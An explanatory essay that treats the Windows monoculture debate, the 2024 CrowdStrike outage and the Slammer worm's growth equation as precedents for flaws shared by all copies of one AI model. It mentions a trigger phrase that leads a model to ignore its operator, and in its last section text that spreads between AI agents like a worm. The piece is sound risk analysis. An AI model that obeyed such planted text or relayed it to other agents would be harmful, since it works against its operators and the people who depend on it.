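# Software Monoculture and the July 2024 CrowdStrike Outage as Precedents for Flaws Shared by Many Copies of One AI Model

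## What identical copies share, and the arithmetic of failing together

In a software monoculture, most machines in a population run the same software and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a crop planted across a whole region. Security specialists adopted it when Microsoft Windows ran on nearly every personal computer. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It warned that the dominance of Windows left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses and worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help) at the same time. On 19 July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

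Many copies of a single AI model share their flaws in a similar way. A company trains a model once and then runs it many thousands of times for hospitals, banks, software firms and private users, and a fault in the model is present in every one of those uses. But the likeness is easy to overstate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with hiring algorithms, warns that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone that uniformity is bad. Algorithmic monoculture means that a single algorithm makes all the decisions in a domain. The main fear there is that the same applicant will be rejected everywhere, which is a different harm from machines that stop working. The warning also applies to the analogy with Windows. The CrowdStrike outage is a guide to AI only to the extent that AI copies share what the crashed machines shared.

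### What the copies have in common

A large language model is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A copy, or instance, is one running use of the model, with its own instructions, conversation and tools. The word "copy" is a little loose, since one group of computers may hold the weights once and serve many conversations from them, but each use is the right unit for counting failures.

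Copies of one AI model can run on identical software. Willison (2024) reproduces a statement by Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the file for one of these models never changes and that every server loads the same file and runs exactly the same software. This is a company's account of its own service at one date, but if it is right, the copies were more alike than the computers in almost any office, where two Windows machines will differ in their drivers, their other programs and the date of their last update.

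Copies with identical weights can still behave differently. Models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness, so two copies can answer the same question differently. The larger difference comes from the text each copy is given. An operator (a business that builds on the model) normally supplies a system prompt, standing instructions placed before every conversation. In the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic gives the example of a user who says she is a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. If the system prompt warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should probably decline, but if it describes medical teams in intensive care, Claude should be more willing to answer. A fault in how the model handles such questions could therefore appear every day in one business's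 copies and never in another's.

Developers cannot control some copies of their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such a release is irreversible. It also notes that others can more easily modify such a model, so the modified versions may share most of the original's flaws and add some of their own.

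### Three conditions for a mass failure

A latent flaw is a defect that is present in every copy but does no harm until some condition triggers it. Geer and colleagues described most computer attacks as communications that exploit "latent flaws" already in the software. Latent flaws include more than security holes. In an AI model, one might be a wrong drug dose or a phrase that reliably leads the model to ignore its operator.

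Millions of machines can carry a latent flaw for years without incident. A mass failure that does serious damage needs three conditions together:

1. Every copy, or nearly every copy, has the flaw.
2. A common trigger reaches many copies at about the same time. A common trigger is an event or input that sets off the same latent flaw in all of them.
3. The copies sit where their failure matters.

Without the second condition, the flaw causes separate incidents over time, and people have time to notice the pattern and fix it. The trigger may be hostile, such as a worm, but it can also be an update, or a date that a program mishandles and every clock reaches on the same day. Sameness also makes a hostile trigger easier to build. According to Geer and colleagues, the Nimda and Slammer worms spread at high rates because they "did not have to guess much" about computers that nearly all had the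 same vulnerabilities.

Technical discussion most often omits the third condition. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a single-model form of systemic risk, in which one model underpins hundreds of applications across critical infrastructure and a single point of failure causes widespread simultaneous disruption. They criticise the European Union's AI Act on this ground. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold may miss a smaller system deep inside critical infrastructure and may catch a huge model that hardly anyone depends on, because training compute doesn't measure where a model's copies are used.

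### The engineers' term: common-cause failure

Reliability engineers encountered this problem decades before AI models existed. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components for one shared reason, and backups of the same kind don't protect against it. A nuclear plant keeps more than one emergency diesel generator in case one fails, but the spares are of little use if bad maintenance has damaged them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* reports that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, they have occurred in virtually all complex technological systems that rely on redundancy. The note adds that engineers have no standard definition of the term and that it means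 different things to different people.

In the account the NRC follows, a common-cause failure requires components that are susceptible to some root cause and a coupling factor that exposes several of them to it, such as a shared design, manufacturer, maintenance crew or environment. Identical weights are about as strong as a coupling factor can be.

Components fail together if they are out of action during the same period of need, even if a shared cause such as poor maintenance brings them down at slightly different times. For AI copies, that period could be an hour or a month, depending on the job.

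Failures with a shared cause don't have to look alike. The NRC gives the example of a motor-operated valve that fails because someone set its limit switch wrongly, an error caused by poor control of written procedures. Even if the limit switch on the twin valve is set correctly, the same poor control could have led someone to install that valve's packing wrongly. Similarly, two copies of a model might make errors that seem unrelated, such as inventing a legal citation and deleting a file, and both errors might come from one fault in training.

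Under a third NRC rule, when one generator has failed and its twin then passes a test, analysts do not count the pass as removing the potential for common-cause failure. This is partly because these assessments look back at near misses, and an analyst who counted every success as certain would have to put the risk of every event short of core damage at zero. The rule also illustrates that a year of good performance by one copy is evidence that it has not met the trigger, but only weak evidence that it lacks the flaw.

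### The arithmetic, with 10,000 copies

Suppose N copies are running and each fails on a given day with probability p. Let X be 1 for a copy that fails and 0 for one that does not, so the number of failures that day, S, is the sum of the N values of X. The expected value of S is Np, whether or not the copies fail independently, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

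The spread around that average is another matter. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread as a number of failures. For one copy the variance is p(1 − p). For a sum, one adds the N single variances and then a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If every pair has correlation r, each covariance is r·p(1 − p). The total is

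Var(S) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r).

Here r is the error correlation, which measures how much more often two copies fail together than they would if their failures were independent. An r of 0 means they fail together no more often than that, and an r of 1 means that whenever one fails, so does the other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to votes by a team of AI agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the factor 1 + (N − 1)r to papers by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

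With 10,000 copies and p at 0.001 a day, the mean is 10 failures a day. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3.2. Most days bring between 4 and 16 failures, and a day with 30 or more would come about once in eleven thousand years. If r is 0.01, a connection too weak to notice by watching two copies side by side, the standard deviation rises to about 32. Since the count cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide around a mean of 10 requires many quiet days and a few very bad ones. If r is 1, the mean is still 10, but all the copies fail together, so 999 days in 1,000 pass with no failure and all 10,000 copies fail on the other day.

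The same formula yields a more intuitive measure. Divide S by N to get the share of copies that fail; its variance is p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For M independent copies the variance of the share would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent copies:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for repeated answers from a language model. The idea comes from survey sampling, where thirty interviews on one street give less information than thirty across a country. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces this "design effect" to Kish in 1965. In the example, M is 10,000 divided by 100.99, or about 99, so the share of machines that fail on a given day varies as much as it would among 99 machines that failed independently.

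Adding copies hardly helps, because M approaches 1/r as N grows and never exceeds it. With r at 0.01, the limit is 100, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises M only from 99.0 to 99.9. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the result in terms of variance. If a positive correlation persists as copies are added, the variance of the share levels off at p(1 − p)r instead of shrinking to zero.

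Many runs of one model can be worth fewer than two independent judgments. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times each. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation among the ten ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made them worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Even for the least correlated model, ten more ratings would have raised the total only from 1.81 to 1.89. However, these runs all faced the same item, which is like assuming that all the copies have already met a common trigger. Copies doing different work on an ordinary day should be much less correlated.

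### Why the shape matters when the average does not change

Correlated failures make backups less useful. Suppose a hospital runs a second copy of the same model to take over if the first fails. If each copy has a probability p of 0.001 of failing on a given day, and the correlation between their failures is r, the chance that both fail on the same day is p² + r·p(1 − p). If the copies fail independently, this is one in a million. If r is 0.01, it is about eleven in a million, so even a faint correlation makes a double failure about eleven times as likely. If r is 1, it is one in a thousand, the same as the chance of a single copy failing, so the second copy adds no protection.

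Even at the faint correlation, further backups may add almost no protection. Suppose r comes entirely from a rare shock that makes every copy fail at once, about one day in 100,000. Two copies then fail together on about eleven days in a million, three copies on about ten, and twenty copies still on about ten. Geer and colleagues made this argument in words in 2003. They wrote that redundancy protects well and cheaply against random faults, but that more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help if an attack can reach them all. They recommended diversity against such attacks, meaning more than one kind of machine and more than one brand of operating system.

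Harm may also grow faster than the number of copies that fail at once. Suppose a repair crew can restore 50 copies a day. Over 1,000 days, the independent fleet and the fully connected one each suffer 10,000 failures on average. In the independent fleet, about ten copies fail each day and the crew restores them within the day, so the total loss is about 10,000 copy-days. In the fully connected fleet, the crew has nothing to repair for 999 days and then faces 10,000 failures at once. Clearing them takes 200 days, and the total loss is about a million copy-days, a hundred times as much.

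If harm equals the square of the number of failures, S, then the average harm is the variance of S plus the square of its mean. In the example, that is 110 units with independent copies, about 1,110 with r at 0.01, and 100,000 if all copies always fail together. Actual harm will not follow a square law exactly. Hacker and colleagues claim more broadly that systemic failures can produce collective harms greater than the sum of the individual ones, as when an institution stops functioning altogether.

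Clustering is an advantage when a single failure is enough to do the damage, for example because any one copy could leak the same secret. The independent fleet would have a day without any failure about once in sixty years, while the fully connected fleet would have 999 such days in 1,000. Where harm is strictly proportional to the number of failures, correlation doesn't change the average harm. The case against uniformity therefore depends on harm that grows faster than the number of failures, or on backups that people are counting on. Both are common in the places the third condition describes, but they have to be shown for each use.

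### What one correlation leaves open

The formula cannot show how likely a total failure is, even when r has been measured. Below are three fleets of 10,000 copies, each with p at 0.001 and an average pairwise correlation of almost exactly 0.01. All three have a mean of 10 failures, a standard deviation of about 32 and an effective number of about 99 or 100.

| Pattern of failure | What the operators see | Chance that all 10,000 fail on a given day |
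|---|---|---|
| A rare shock fells every copy; otherwise failures are independent | About 10 scattered failures on almost every day, then a total loss about once in 270 years | About 1 in 100,000 |
| One day in eleven is bad, and on it each copy fails independently with probability 0.011 | No failures on most days, about 110 on the bad ones | Practically zero |
| The copies form 100 separate groups of 100, and each group fails as a block | One block of 100 fails on about one day in ten | Practically zero |

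The last pattern is plausible for AI, since all the copies under one operator's system prompt could form such a group. For the same reason, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which analyses panels of AI judges, treats the failure of all judges together and the failure of a vulnerable subgroup as different cases. It describes the effective number as a summary of average dependence only.

How often the whole fleet fails together depends on more than the pairwise correlation r. Let q be the probability that a copy fails given everything that reaches the fleet on a particular day; q varies from day to day and has average p. If the copies fail independently once the day's conditions are fixed, the covariance of any two copies equals the variance of q, so r = Var(q)/(p(1 − p)). The chance that all N fail is the average of q^N, which depends almost entirely on how often q comes very close to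 1. Two fleets can have the same p and the same variance of q but differ greatly in how often that happens. The correlation does set an upper limit, because all the copies cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. For p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the true rate may be anywhere from zero to about one day in 91,000, or once in 250 years.

It also follows that r depends on the inputs the copies face and is not a fixed property of the weights. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* attributes the correlation among repeated samples from one model to variation in item difficulty, since the samples fail together on the hard items. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, goes further, arguing that any finding of excess agreement depends on the analyst's choice of a baseline for independence and of which models and items to study. An analyst who allows for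 hard questions in the baseline will find less excess agreement than one who does not.

A year of logs in which no common trigger arrived will yield a low r, even though all the copies could fail on the first day of the next year. Estimating the chance of such a mass failure requires evidence about which flaws every copy has and which channels reach all the copies at once.

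## The case against a single operating system, and its critics

Software monoculture became a public controversy on 24 September 2003, when Dan Geer and six co-authors released *CyberInsecurity*. Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, and his co-authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. *CyberInsecurity* claimed that uniform software is dangerous whoever makes it, and that Microsoft's conduct made the danger worse. Evidence against the second claim does not necessarily refute the first.

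### The argument

The argument starts from Windows' market share, because a flaw that an attacker finds in such a widely used system is present on nearly every desktop PC. Besides the American figure of 94 percent, Geer and colleagues cited an estimate by the research firm OneStat that Windows held more than 97 percent of its market. eWeek's *Windows Dominance a Hindrance to Security* (2003) put its share of the world's desktop PCs above 90 percent.

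Geer and colleagues then argued that only two kinds of attack can hurt a whole society. One strikes a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control or the computers that handle emergency calls. A country knows where those targets are and can concentrate trained people and money on protecting them. The other is a cascade, in which each captured machine attacks more machines. Cascades spread through home and office computers at the edge of the network, whose owners are not security experts and do not want to be.

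Since backups of the same kind do not stop a cascade, Geer and colleagues saw diversification as the only defence left.

Geer and colleagues thought patching was not keeping up with the flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many home users did not understand patches, and operators of critical systems would not install them casually, so known flaws remained on both groups' machines. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the flaw it exploited was already six months old.

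Geer and colleagues' argument is weakest on the number of flaws in Windows. Estimates at the time put the amount of code in Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times that of their competitors. Geer and colleagues applied a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code volume and inferred 15 to 35 times as many flaws, without counting any. The main argument does not depend on this step. Perry Metzger, a co-author, told reporters that the problem would be the same if every machine on earth ran Mac OS X (Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*).

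They did not expect the market to correct itself. Microsoft had tied its applications closely to Windows, so a firm that left Windows also had to give up Office, and anyone who exchanged documents with Office users needed Office too.

### The remedies, the publisher and Geer's dismissal

Geer and colleagues' most concrete proposal was to cap any operating system at 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted regulators to make Microsoft publish the specifications of its main interfaces, and they suggested forbidding new releases of Office on Windows until equivalent Linux and Mac versions existed. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies and leave machines just as uniform.

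The report was published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had taken part in the antitrust cases against Microsoft. Its members included AOL, Oracle and Sun. In its introduction to the report, the association accused Microsoft of making its software more complex in order to shut out competitors illegally, and said that it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Accounts differ on whether the association funded the report. Bridis (2003), in *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, wrote for the Associated Press that it had, while Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, relayed the authors' statement that it had neither paid them nor funded the writing. Several of the proposed remedies would have helped Microsoft's competitors whether or not they improved security, so the association's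 interest matters more when judging the remedies than the diagnosis.

Geer lost his job within a day. @stake, which counted Microsoft among its clients, announced on Thursday 25 September that his last day had been Tuesday, although he had introduced himself to reporters as its employee on Wednesday. Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in the decision. A mailing-list post by Stormwalker (2003), *More on Dan Geer*, quotes a *Computerworld* story in which an unnamed @stake official confirmed the firing and attributed it to "ethics and respect for clients". In the same story, @stake's research director did not dispute the premise that diverse systems carry less risk. *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) reports Geer as saying that he had asked nine academics to sign and that all of them found the subject too controversial for people in their position. The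 number of people who publicly endorsed the argument or kept silent is therefore poor evidence of whether it was sound.

### The farming analogy

The usual example of a crop failure is the Irish potato famine of 1845 to 1849. Schneier explains in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that the Irish planted one variety of potato, and because the plants were genetically identical, a rot caused by *Phytophthora infestans* could destroy them all. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties, each suited to its own soil and climate, so a single disease was unlikely to kill every one. In the comparison with computers, the operating system is the potato variety, and an attack that exploits one of its flaws is the rot.

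Biologists drew the parallel with biological monocultures before security specialists made it famous. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* observing that a dominant operating system had made it easier to share data and, for the same reason, to spread virulent programs.

Unlike a potato disease, a virus writer can think. Scott Charney of Microsoft had raised this objection before he debated Geer in June 2004. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, replied that evolution needs only some process of selection, so an intelligent opponent merely speeds it up. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the difference makes a monoculture safer. But the difference also makes diversity a weaker remedy, because a virus writer can study the next system and adapt to it deliberately.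 Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, pointed out that a mixture of systems helps against random, independent faults, but an adversary can defeat two systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. Running two systems also costs the defender about twice as much.

Geer also placed the burden of proof on those who deny that nature's lessons apply to computing. An analogy is too weak to justify that. It can suggest that uniform machines will fail together, but how often they will has to be measured.

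### Are the machines alike enough?

Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, disputed two terms in the argument, "essentially the same software" and "cascading failures". The security engineer Marcus Ranum similarly disputed the first, writing that his own computer was Windows plus a bewildering combination of patch levels, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus files, and that no two machines would ever match in all of them.

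By 2010 Schneier had accepted this objection to the paper he had co-written. His evidence was the Storm worm, which reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. The rest had updated antivirus software, sat inside locked-down networks, or differed in some other way that protected them. Engineers also wrote and distributed patches during outbreaks.

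Geer replied that a monoculture exists once machines pass "a critical threshold of common vulnerability", even if they are not identical, and that people may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. His later essay *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007) offers a number for the threshold, citing George Mason University simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike. If that figure is right, the 2003 ceiling of 50 percent was too high, since two systems with half the market each would both exceed the threshold. But the 40 percent threshold comes from simulations, and the Storm figures suggest that the share of machines open to any one attack is far smaller than the share running Windows.

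Ranum's objection is weaker for copies of one AI model, which all have the same weights. The copies still differ in their system prompts, conversations and tools, and they may also run on different hardware and software.

Products sold under different brands can also form a monoculture. Geer's example was a set of flaws in equipment that used SNMP, a protocol for managing networks. Many manufacturers made the equipment, but nearly all of them relied on one compiler for the notation in which the protocol is written, and therefore on one body of code.

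Aucsmith also queried the word "cascading", which Geer used for a chain in which an attack turns each victim into an attacker. Common-cause failure requires no chain, because a shared cause can reach every machine directly. Showing that chains usually die out therefore answers the argument about worms but not the one about shared causes.

### What diversity costs, and who pays

In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Aucsmith compared a computer department to an airline. Airlines standardise, he said, because one type of aircraft is cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, even though flying as many types as possible would prevent a single design defect from grounding the whole fleet. He added that living things also share much of their machinery, such as the Krebs cycle, the chain of reactions by which cells release energy. Their diversity, he thought, lies mostly in their defences,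 and computers likewise differ in their firewalls and antivirus programs.

Buyers found software diversity too expensive, and Geer had never claimed it was cheap. After Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines in 2003, the airline weighed adding a second platform against better protecting the first. Its head of information security told eWeek in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that "it came down to economics", since each system would have needed its own specialists.

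A decision that makes sense for one airline may still be bad for everyone together. The computer scientist Ed Felten examined this problem in *Monoculture* (2004), a post on his blog, Freedom to Tinker. Users of a popular product bear what he called a monoculture penalty, because attackers prefer common targets and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. But compatibility makes a popular product more useful. Felten allowed that buyers might weigh the two correctly and that monoculture might be efficient. His main reasons for doubting it were that monopolists often behave less efficiently than competing firms and that adopting a popular product creates an externality, a harm to people outside the decision. Each new user raises the penalty for all existing users but has no incentive to take that into account.

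Felten left the model for an economist to build, but a toy version shows what his argument needs. Let n people use the popular product, and let the alternative be worth nothing to them. Compatibility is worth bn a year to each user. If the product's attraction for attackers and the ease of spread each grow in proportion to n, the penalty per user grows with their product, cn². People join as long as bn exceeds cn², so the market settles at n = b/c. The total benefit to all users is

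W = n(bn − cn²) = bn² − cn³,

which peaks where 2bn = 3cn², that is, at n = 2b/(3c). The market therefore overshoots, and a third of the users would have done everyone a service by choosing something else.

If the penalty per user is instead only cn, the overshoot disappears, because each newcomer ignores both the harm done to others and the compatibility brought to them, and the two cancel out. Felten's externality leads to too much uniformity only if the harm rises faster with market share than the benefit does. It is plausible that harm from worms rises this way, but nobody in the dispute measured it.

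### Are two systems better than one?

Schneier's 2010 essay raises objections other than cost. He argues that two operating systems provide very little diversity compared with hundreds of potato varieties, so "two is little better than one". Staff who must run both will know each less well, and experts can lock down a single system better than ordinary administrators can configure two. Worse, a network is about as secure as its weakest component, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components.

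Bradner (2004) had already noted the shortage of choices. If an organisation used ten vendors that shared no code, an attack would put about 10 percent of its machines at risk, but he doubted that anyone could name more than three options for personal computers. He called the talk of monoculture, including his own, "accurate but irrelevant".

A simple calculation shows where Schneier is right. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and each operating system suffers one mass failure in ten years. With a single system, the organisation loses 1,000 machines once. With two systems that share no flaws, it loses 500 machines twice. The total number of machines lost is the same. But if harm grows with the square of the number lost at once, total harm falls from 1,000,000 units to 500,000, and ten systems would cut it to 100,000. "Little better" therefore understates the benefit of a second system,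 at least for an organisation that can keep working on half its machines.

The result reverses if the machines trust one another. An intruder who breaks into either kind can then reach all 1,000, so the organisation suffers two total losses instead of one. Schneier's weakest-link argument is therefore strong for break-ins that spread through trust. It is much weaker for faults that stop a machine, because a crashed Windows computer does not stop the Linux computer beside it unless the Linux computer depends on it.

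### Monoculture with automated diversity

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving its desktops to nearly the same versions of one operating system and one application suite. Its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop on the risks, which took place that October with 18 speakers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) contains a report by Fred Schneider (not Schneier) and Ken Birman, both of Cornell, who concluded that the effect of uniformity depends on the kind of attack.

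Configuration attacks exploit mistakes made in setting up a machine. *CS5412*, a set of lecture slides (Birman, 2014), gives the example of a mail program installed with a back door left open. Uniformity helps here because experts can work out one sound configuration and copy it everywhere. If every machine is set up differently, at least one of them will almost certainly be set up wrong.

Technology attacks exploit the software builder's programming or design errors. Uniformity does harm here, as Geer and colleagues had said. Trust attacks exploit an assumption that some machine or person is legitimate. In his slides, Birman mentions a hospital worker who uses authorized access to peek at a celebrity's records. Within a group of machines that trust one another, diversity makes matters worse because it gives an intruder more ways in, a point Schneier also made two years later.

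Schneider and Birman advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture and to add automated diversity against technology attacks. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), they called the combination "a very sensible defense". Their case rests on a belief that configuration attacks were the most common kind. Workshop participants had no data on this, but according to the report, the National Security Agency could check. Schneider and Birman also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the configuration mistakes were gone.

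Automated diversity means randomly varying the internals of each installed program without changing its behaviour. The best-known form, address-space randomisation, varies the numbered addresses at which a running program keeps its instructions and data in memory. This helps against an attack called a buffer overflow, in which the attacker sends more input than the program has reserved room for. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address at which the program is due to continue. The attacker substitutes the address of instructions that serve the attack. If every machine arranges its memory identically, the same address works on all of them.

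With randomisation, the operating system chooses new positions for the main areas of memory. These include the stack, which holds a program's short-term variables, and the heap, which holds data that must last longer. The flaw remains, but the attacker no longer knows which address to supply. A wrong guess usually sends the program somewhere meaningless, and one speaker at the workshop said the program then typically stops within two to four instructions.

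The protection is probabilistic. If there are 256 equally likely positions and an attacker tries one guess on each of a million machines, about 3,900 machines fall to the attacker and the program probably crashes on the other 996,000 or so. Those crashes may be enough for an attacker who only wants disruption. Schneider and Birman said that the method turns break-ins into outages and does not help systems that must stay running. They added that a crash can leave a record of memory that reveals the random layout, and that researchers had successfully attacked several such schemes.

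Randomisation does not protect against errors of logic. Its changes are "semantics-preserving", so the program must still turn the same inputs into the same outputs. If a payroll program treats 2100 as a leap year, every randomised copy will make the same mistake on the same day. A bad setting also affects every copy, because each one reads the setting and correctly does what it specifies. Randomisation does not help when the weakness lies in a shared protocol either. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of SYN flooding, in which an attacker opens many connections and never completes them. Any program that follows the protocol will wait for the missing replies.

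Most of the important latent flaws in an AI model are more like the leap-year mistake than the buffer overflow. Moving the model's weights elsewhere in memory would not change its answers. The ordinary programs that run the model can still benefit from randomisation.

### What happened afterwards

In the short run, buyers sided with the critics. Three years after the report, eWeek still put Windows' share of the desktop market at 97 percent, and the Department of Homeland Security, which members of Congress had questioned about monoculture in 2003, was still using it. The same article reported that Microsoft planned to put address-space randomisation into Windows Vista, and Geer claimed "total vindication". He was partly right, since Microsoft had accepted that identical internals help attackers. But the change made Windows more varied inside without reducing its market share. That is closer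 to what Birman and Schneider later recommended than to the 2003 report's ceiling on market share. Before Vista went on sale, eWeek predicted that the technique would block most of the overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks.

Schneier told eWeek in 2006 that the world was at even more risk than in 2003. Four years later he still called monoculture dangerous but thought investing in protecting existing systems was more important. Microsoft's improvement supported that view. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) said that much of the original argument had assumed Microsoft had a culture of insecurity, and that the company had since come to take security seriously. That change removes some flaws but does not make the systems less uniform.

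Evidence for the broader claim also came from software other than Microsoft's. *OpenSSL*, a 2014 post by chicksdaddy on the technology site Slashdot, presented a new post by Geer under a headline that called OpenSSL the new face of monoculture. Many websites and devices use OpenSSL, a free encryption library, without being locked in, so a remedy aimed at monopolists would not have addressed their shared dependence on it.

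The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 bears out the fear that a single failure could disrupt critical services that share the same software. The mechanism differed from the one Geer and colleagues described, since there was no attacker and no machine infected another. In The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, the security executive Katie Moussouris blamed a faulty update that people presumed safe and that went out automatically at scale. She thought the same could happen with any vendor's security update.

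The 2024 outage is also awkward for the critics. Schneier had listed the rapid delivery of patches and antivirus signatures among the reasons why no worm infects everyone, but the faulty CrowdStrike update reached machines through the same kind of rapid delivery. The passage in the 2003 report closest to the event is a minor one on patching, in which Geer and colleagues observed that patches regularly create new flaws and that some users hold them back until they have tested them.

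## How worms spread through identical machines, and prompts through AI agents

The rapid patching that Schneier relied on helps only if people patch faster than the worm spreads. A short equation gives the speed of worms that search the internet at random. Most of its terms have counterparts in a newer problem, text that makes an AI agent (a model that can use tools and send messages) forward it to other agents.

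### How a scanning worm works

The first internet worm, the Morris worm, appeared in 1988. Urgent Communications' *Zero-click GenAI worm spreads malware, poisoning models* says it took down a tenth of the internet, but this is a rough figure from the trade press. There is much better data on later worms, because researchers had begun to record traffic sent to large blocks of unused addresses. Such addresses get almost no legitimate traffic, so the packets that arrive come mostly from worms and other attacks. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes one block that covered about 1/256 of all internet addresses and so received about one in every 256 packets from a worm that picked its targets at random.

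The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database and in the desktop version of the same engine. Each infected computer ran a short loop:

1. It generated a random internet address.
2. It sent that address one packet of 404 bytes, which contained the whole worm.
3. If a vulnerable database was listening there, the packet overflowed its memory and the database began to run the worm.
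4. The new victim started the same loop, and the first computer carried on with its own.

Slammer did harm through the traffic it generated, which filled infected sites' connections and crashed network equipment. It carried no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

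### The growth equation

Let V be the number of vulnerable machines and i the share of them that the worm has infected. Each infected machine sends s scans a second to addresses drawn at random from A = 2^32, or about 4.29 billion. A scan finds a vulnerable machine with probability V/A, and that machine is still uninfected with probability 1 − i. There are iV infected machines, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

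V·di/dt = iV · s · (V/A) · (1 − i).

Dividing both sides by V and writing b for sV/A gives

di/dt = b·i(1 − i).

Here b is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine hits per second. Lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, give a simple case: if each infected machine scans 250 addresses per unit of time and 2 percent of addresses run the vulnerable server, b is 5. Early in an outbreak, 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the infected number doubles every ln 2/b, or about 0.693/b, seconds. Later, more and more scans hit machines that already have the worm, and the curve bends into an S. The exact solution is

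i(t) = e^(b(t − T)) / (1 + e^(b(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. A July 2001 post to the Security Incidents mailing list derived this formula and fitted it to traffic from Code Red, a worm that had just struck. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, then predicted much faster worms, and Slammer appeared the following January.

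For Slammer, V was about 75,000. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that an infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second on average in the early phase. This gives

b = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.29 billion ≈ 0.07 per second,

and a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The agreement is good but loose. They also put the infection rate at about 7 new machines a minute for each infected one and call that equivalent to 8.5 seconds, whereas in the equation 7 a minute gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds.

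The equation predicts that Slammer, starting from one machine, would infect half its victims in 2 minutes 41 seconds and 90 percent in a little over 3 minutes. The real worm took up to 10 minutes to reach 90 percent because its own scans used up the available bandwidth. At 4,000 scans a second each, all 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million scans a second, but the measured peak was about 55 million.

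If half the owners had chosen a different database, the vulnerable population would have been 37,500. Since b is proportional to V, it would also have halved, and the doubling time would have risen from about 10 seconds to about 20. The worm would then have taken 6 minutes to reach 90 percent instead of 3. Many sites began to filter Slammer's packets within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine. Those filters would still have come too late against the slower worm. With 20,000 vulnerable machines, the equation gives about 11 minutes, which fits Moore and colleagues' warning that less popular software had become a workable target.

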